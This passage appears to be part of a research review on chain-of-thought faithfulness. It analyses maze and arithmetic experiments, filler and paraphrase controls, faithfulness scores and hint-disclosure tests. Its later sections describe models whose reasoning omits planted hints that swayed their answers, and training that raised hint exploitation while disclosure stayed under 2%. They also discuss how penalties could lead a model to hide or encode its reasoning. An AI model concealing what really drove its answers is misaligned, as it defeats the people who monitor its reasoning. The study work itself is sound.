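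Correct records may also have a disadvantage unrelated to their meaning. A model has to write a long sequence without mistakes, and an error could mislead it when it gives the path. Across the test mazes, the first error was a malformed entry in 36% of the outputs from the small model trained on correct records, compared with 10% after swapped training. Such errors do less harm to a model that has learned to ignore its record.

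Correct records clearly helped Qwen3-8B on depth-first mazes, raising its accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%. Training it on swapped records worked no better than training it on paths alone for any maze type in the table, and worked considerably worse on the cave-like mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3 results as largely consistent with those of the small model, because swapped training greatly improved on the untrained model's 1.3% on Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone improved accuracy just as much. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3 may already have seen maze problems and only needed to learn the answer format.

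One of their most striking results lacks the same comparison. When they trained small models on a different type of maze, the swapped version solved 95.4% of drunkard's-walk mazes and the correct version 62.1%. A second run with different starting weights gave similar results, 87.8% and 66.3%. They report no model trained on paths alone for that data, so the irrelevant records may not have helped.

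### What correct answers alone can teach

Two of the maze researchers later helped run the comparison on mathematics. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers from scratch on iGSM, a set of generated word problems. Each problem comes with a map of which quantities depend on which, so software can check every step. The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23.

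| Reasoning in the training data | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None, only the answer | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

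Training on unrelated reasoning gave 82% accuracy, compared with 88% for a model trained only on answers, so the unrelated reasoning did not improve accuracy. That model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, which a network can plausibly do without writing anything down. At 15 operations it scored 19.9%, not far above the 15% it would get by always answering zero. The meaning of the reasoning mattered most on long problems, where written intermediate results are most useful.

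Small models trained from scratch thus gave opposite results on the mazes and the word problems. Irrelevant text may have helped on the mazes because a network can do much of the search in parallel, because the search records are very long, or because of something else about mazes. Neither study tests these explanations. Qwen3-8B did not behave like the maze solvers, so other large language models may not either.

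The scrambled examples show why a reasoning text can fail a strict check and still be useful. Puduppully and colleagues randomly reordered the words and numbers in only the opening sentences. The trained models learned to write a scrambled opening followed by well-formed steps. The study's software rejected all of these chains, but with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model trained only on answers. The later steps could supply useful intermediate results, and the scrambled opening might do so too. For this reason, *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry information from one forward pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is what a reader understands from the same tokens.

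The software also rejects chains for errors that don't change the result. If two quantities both equal 21 and a step uses the wrong one, the result is still correct, but the software rejects the chain. Even the model trained only on correct reasoning made such mistakes on harder problems. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid chain, and about half of those chains had no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem.

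## What the results say about faithfulness

Paraphrasing may or may not harm the answers, and filler may or may not help, which gives four possible results. The table assumes that the chain clearly raises accuracy, that a sham edit does no harm, and that the edited text doesn't state the answer.

| Paraphrase | Filler | What the result supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Useless | The chain's content helps, and extra tokens alone don't. | The meaning or the order of the steps carries a code. The model does unwritten work that starts from the written results. The chain leaves out something that affected the answer. |
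| Harmless | Helpful | Extra tokens can produce some of the gain. | The filler acts as a cue and gives no extra room to compute. The model uses the content whenever there is some. The chain leaves something out. |
| Harmful | Useless | The original text contained something useful that the paraphrase lost. | That something was a code, a dropped step or an expression of doubt. The new style may also have disturbed the model. |
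| Harmful | Helpful | The model benefits both from extra tokens and from something the paraphrase lost. | Any of the explanations in the two rows above. |

No row supports the claim that the chain is faithful. Both controls change the text and measure the effect on the answer, so they test reliance. The first row comes closest because it rules out two ways a chain could mislead a reader, but three others remain possible.

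A model can also belong in different rows for different tasks. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 21 points on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems. But Brauer and colleagues note that, on questions that require combining three facts, Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised the same model's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

### Why the gains can't be subtracted

In the invented example from the section on design, the model got 40% of the questions right without a chain, 46% with filler, 85% with a paraphrased chain and 88% with the full chain. Very different accounts fit these numbers, so we can't conclude that 6 points of the 48-point gain came from extra tokens, 3 from the wording and 39 from the content.

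The model may read the chain much as a person would, and use the extra positions only on a few questions that it can nearly solve in one pass. Or it may do most of the computation internally, at the positions of a real chain, starting from a few written numbers. In the baker's problem, it could take the 84 from the text and work out both 48 and 12 while it writes "After selling 36, the baker has". A paraphrase would then do little harm because it keeps the 84, while a row of dots would lack the number the model needs to start the computation. The 6 points from filler may also not come from computation at all, and a code in the order of the steps may produce part of the remaining gain.

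Writing the example as a two-by-two table shows what is missing.

| | No unwritten work at the extra positions | Unwritten work possible |
|---|---|---|
| No useful text | 40% (immediate answer) | 46% (filler) |
| Useful text | Unknown | 88% (full chain) |

The subtraction assumes that the unknown figure is 82%, so unwritten work adds 6 points whether or not there is useful text. If the figure is 88%, unwritten work adds nothing to a real chain. If it's 50%, unwritten work adds 38 points, but only when there is useful text to work on. Neither control measures this figure, so even if a row of dots doesn't improve accuracy, the model could still do a great deal of unstated computation in a real chain.

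Measuring it would require keeping the text while removing whatever the model had computed at the text's positions. *CASE* partly does this by comparing two versions. In one, the model can't attend to the question while it answers, but it can use the internal states from when it wrote the chain, which may contain information about the question. In the other, the software deletes the question and the model processes the chain again from the text alone. Accuracy was 94.4% with the old states and 93.8% without them on ARC-Easy, and 86.8% and 85.6% on ARC-Challenge. With 500 questions per test, differences that small could be due to chance.

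So any information from the question held at the chain's positions added little on these two tasks. But both tasks use fairly easy science questions, and a chain that states its answer leaves the model nothing to compute. A test with hard multi-step problems and chains that stop before the answer would be much more informative.

### Calling a chain faithful when filler changes the answer

Lanham and colleagues tested whether dots make a model more accurate than answering immediately. Later researchers turned the filler test into a different measure, which counts how often the answer changes when dots replace the chain. They call a chain faithful if replacing it changes the answer.

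The score compares the filler dots with the full chain and leaves out the no-chain baseline, so it can't show whether the dots helped. In the invented example, replacing the chain with dots reduces the number of correct answers from 440 to 230, so at least 210 of the 500 answers must change and the score is at least 0.42. Removing the chain without adding dots reduces the number to 200, and the score would be at least 0.48. In both cases, the score mostly reflects how much the model depends on a chain for these questions.

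*CASE* (July 2026) uses the score as one of four measures of faithfulness. By its definition, a chain is faithful if the question affects the answer only through the chain:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x),

where z is the question, x the chain and y the answer. A chain that consisted only of the words "The answer is C" could satisfy this perfectly. *CASE* acknowledges the danger, and warns that training a model too directly toward this goal could produce chains that simply give the answer away.

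The method has two parts. Special training teaches the model to follow its chain even when the question is missing or contains a misleading cue. Then, when the model answers, the software blocks its attention to the question. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Filler score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2 | 0.042 |
| Special training only | 94.6 | 0.078 |
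| Question hidden only | 93.4 | 0.610 |
| Both | 94.4 | 0.636 |

Hiding the question accounts for nearly all of the increase in reliance, and it requires no training. The model does rely more on its chain, since it can no longer answer straight from the question. But the original model writes its chains as before, so the text itself is no more informative. When the filler test also replaces the chain with dots, the model has only the answer options, the dots, and whatever the dots' positions picked up from the question. A high score is then close to guaranteed, because a model guessing at random among four options would change its answer three quarters of the time.

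On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the trained Llama model's score rose as the software hid more of the question, from 0.326 with none hidden to 0.852 with half hidden and 0.950 with all of it hidden. Accuracy at those three settings was 71.8%, 74.4% and 71.4%.

The highest scores on StrategyQA are also suspicious because the questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would keep its original answer about half the time and score near 0.5. But Qwen3-8B scored 0.926 before any changes and 0.998 with the full method. Most likely, the model often gave no usable answer after the dots, and the formula counted that as a change.

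### The score depends on what the model already knows

Accuracy limits how high the score can go. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly with its chain and a share *b* without it, it must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of them. When each question has only one correct answer, the model's answer doesn't change on those questions, so the score, which is the share of answers that change, can't exceed 2 − a − b. On ARC (Easy), the model that Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time with and without a chain, so at most 8% of its answers could change, however it reached them.

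Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the eight tasks they tested, which is one of their best-known findings. They counted how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated a high rate as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. On seven of the tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion mostly changed their answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model did.

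Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of open models and found similar patterns in some of them. They also found that the smallest models often preferred a particular answer letter. A model that nearly always picks A gives the same answer with and without a chain, regardless of how it reasons.

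To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without a chain, and measured how often the model still picked the same letter:

corrected score = (share of answers that are the same with and without a chain) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling).

A model that always picks A gets 1 / 1 = 1. A strong model might give the same answer with and without a chain 90% of the time. When the options are shuffled, it still picks the right answer wherever it moves, so with four options it picks the same letter only about 25% of the time. Its score is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. A higher score means less faithful reasoning, as in the original score.

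Before the correction, the score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 is a perfect fit). Afterwards the relationship was strong (R² = 0.74), and the more accurate models looked less faithful. Bentham and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the score, and reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically writes less faithful chains. A capable model may have learned the information in the steps and be able to use it without writing it down. If it writes those steps anyway, the chain can be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on it.

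The correction may produce some of this correlation. As a model gets more accurate, it chooses options more by their content and less by their letter, so the denominator shrinks and the corrected score rises. But the limit of 2 − a − b doesn't depend on the correction, and it also suggests a correlation in the same direction.

Some tests, such as the one in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), avoid the problem by using only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. These questions would all score zero on a test that counts answers that change when the chain is removed. The paper instead looks for concepts that are active inside the model both in the chain and in the prediction, removes them from the internal states behind the prediction, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

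Comparing languages also shows how a model's knowledge affects its reliance on the chain. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They replaced one word of the chain with its opposite and checked whether the probability of the answer fell. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the probability fell in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less training text. On questions that mainly test reasoning, overall reliance hardly changed with the amount of training text. Tests with filler showed the same contrast between the two kinds of question.

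Resck and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its chain when it can't recall the answer. This is plausible, although only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable, compared with 97% in English, and the usable ones may not be typical. Because the researchers measure faithfulness as reliance, they conclude that faithfulness is highest where models have the least knowledge. But the evidence doesn't show that a Yoruba chain describes the model's process any better than an English one, and the researchers acknowledge that a chain can determine the answer without revealing everything that influenced it.

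### Testing the scores on models with known reasons

A faithfulness score would be easier to trust if it were correct in cases where the model's reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such cases in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing what models believe. For example, they might give one copy of a model the false belief that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the false belief that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

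Zaman and Srivastava gave a model both explanations and checked which one each score preferred. The share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score is the score's *diagnosticity*, and a coin flip would get 0.5. They mostly made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to make sure that the explanations mentioned those facts. These are the results for the filler and paraphrase scores:

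| Task | Filler, Qwen 2.5-7B | Filler, Gemma 2 9B | Paraphrase, Qwen 2.5-7B | Paraphrase, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Completing an analogy | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Counting objects | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| Combining several facts | 0.515 | 0.470 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

The filler score was correct about 82% of the time for one model and wrong 72% of the time for the other, on the same task. The paraphrase score was the most consistent of the scores tested. It was significantly better than chance in five of the eight cases, but never rose above 0.61. On the analogy task, the edits often failed, so the scores may not be the cause of the poor results there. On fact-checking, the edits worked almost every time, and the results for the two models differed most.

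These figures are for scores that measure changes in probability. A yes/no version, which records only whether the answer changes, did far worse. For filler with Qwen, its diagnosticity was between 0.004 and 0.050, mostly because of ties, which Zaman and Srivastava count as failures. Two explanations tie if the answer changes for both or for neither. The yes/no version is therefore nearly useless for choosing between two explanations of one answer, but it could still be useful as an average over many questions, which is how *CASE* uses it. *CASE* cites the later conference version of the research as ranking filler among the most reliable scores, but the February 2025 version, which contains the results above, singles out paraphrasing.

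A little algebra suggests why filler does so poorly here. If the score is the fall in the answer's probability, then

score = p(answer | explanation) − p(answer | dots).

Both explanations are for the same question and answer. If the dots are also the same, the second term cancels out, and the explanation that makes the answer more probable scores higher. "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is a good reason to answer no, even for a model that would otherwise say she is a researcher. A persuasive explanation therefore scores well whether or not it gives the model's real reason.

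In later work, Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain with a single ellipsis, because they found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. One possible reason is that if the number of dots depends on the length of the explanation, the second term in the formula no longer cancels, and the length of the filler affects the result. A long row of dots is also stranger input for the model. But a single ellipsis adds almost no extra positions, so using it is close to asking for an immediate answer and can't test whether extra tokens help.

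Researchers disagree about whether an answer that changes under paraphrase is a sign of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues, and later Zaman and Srivastava, treat it as a sign of unfaithfulness. Resck and colleagues treat it as a sign of faithfulness, because their paraphraser altered the chains so much that the answer changed twice as often as after a planted mistake. Both choices make sense for the edits each group used, but comparing their scores without checking what each paraphraser did would be a mistake.

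### The dispute over undisclosed hints

Another common test of faithfulness changes the prompt instead of the chain. The experimenter adds a hint, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced the answer, and the experimenter checks whether the chain mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the chain acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young cites earlier research that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the classification method.

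Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain unfaithful because it leaves out the hint. They argue that a chain is a short summary of an enormous amount of computation, so it has to leave things out, and a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. They also worry that developers might train models to mention hints, which a model could learn to do whether or not the hint had affected its answer.

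They first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the formatting code of the prompt (metadata), or black squares that marked an option. In every combination of model, hint and set of questions, at least 80% of the chains failed to mention the hint. Then they applied other tests to the chains that had failed:

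- **Filler.** The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many combinations, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. For two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, the highest figure was 72%. With the metadata hint, the larger models' answers almost never changed, except for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions.
- **Unlearning.** This test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its immediate answer changes. At least half of the chains from Llama-3.2-3B that qualified for the test had a step that mattered.
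- **Repeated sampling.** They had the small models write 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 chains, this was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two. With the other hints it hardly rose.
- **Swapping chains.** They took a chain written under the hint that didn't mention it, and gave it to the model with the original question, without the hint. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for every small model and set of questions.

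The filler and unlearning results mostly concern different chains, so they aren't two independent confirmations. A chain passes the filler test if the answer changes without it. The unlearning test applies only where the answer is the same without a chain, so a chain that fails the filler test because the model didn't need it can still qualify for the unlearning test. The unlearning test is also lenient, since a single important step is enough for the whole chain to pass.

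Repeated sampling is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose each chain mentions the hint with a probability of 13%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is then

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89,

about the figure for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise, and the different curves for different hints, count against this kind of luck. But the chance of at least one mention can never fall as the number of chains grows. With a probability of 0.1% per chain, 16 chains would give only 1.6%, which would look like the flat curves for the other hints. And a person who monitors a model normally reads the one chain that led to its action.

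Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the chains that mentioned it. They repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains containing none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, which largely answers this concern for those two tests.

The chain-swapping result is the most interesting because it supports both sides. The hint changes the chain and the chain changes the answer, so the chains aren't just added after the hint has settled the answer. Some of the effect may be copying, since some chains state their answer, but the same would be true of any influence that passes through the text. The result is still a problem for anyone reading the chain, because the text pushes the model toward the hinted answer without revealing why it argues for that answer.

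Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the chain false. But the test only counts cases in which adding the hint switched the answer. In those cases, the hint is the most important part of the explanation for the switch, and a chain that omits it doesn't explain the switch. Filler scores can't make up for this omission, because they measure only whether the model used what it wrote. Zaman and Srivastava say that such tests can't verify that a chain includes every influence, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful.

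Information missing from a chain's text can still be present inside the model while it writes. In chains that never used the words of the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava read the internal states with the logit lens and found tokens such as "professor" among the strongest candidates at some positions. These positions were often near the word "answer" or contrasting words such as "however", or at the start of a numbered step. This shows that the positions of a real chain can hold relevant information that the text leaves out, as Brauer and colleagues found for dots, but it doesn't prove that the model used the information there.

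### How a chain can survive paraphrase and still omit a cause

Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers. A is cheaper and B delivers faster. The prompt also mentions that the manager's brother owns B, and this makes the model favour B. Its chain of thought omits the brother and justifies putting speed first on the grounds that late deliveries cost more than the price difference.

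A paraphrase keeps the argument about late deliveries, so the model still chooses B. If the model needs that argument to reach B, replacing the chain with dots changes the answer to A. This is the most reassuring result the two controls can give, because it indicates that the answer depends on the chain's content rather than its wording. The chain would count as faithful on a filler score. But if the company deleted the sentence about the brother and reran the model, the model would write a different argument and choose A.

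The paraphrase can't reveal the brother's influence because the text never mentions him. To find the influence, someone has to suspect the brother first and then change the prompt. This is also the main limitation of hint tests, which detect only the influences the experimenter thought to plant. Resck and colleagues cite evidence from several languages of both reliance and omission. In one study, models relied more on their reasoning in other languages than in English, and in another, nearly all chains failed to mention a misleading hint.

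Training can make a model rely more on hints without making it disclose them. Young describes research by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned this in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

A developer could make this worse by penalising chains that mention using a hint. Lanham and colleagues suggested that such penalties might lead a model to disguise its reasoning in a code, but it would be simpler for the model to leave the hint out, and then there would be no code for paraphrasing to remove. If the chain described ordinary work and didn't mention the hint, paraphrasing it probably wouldn't change the model's answer.
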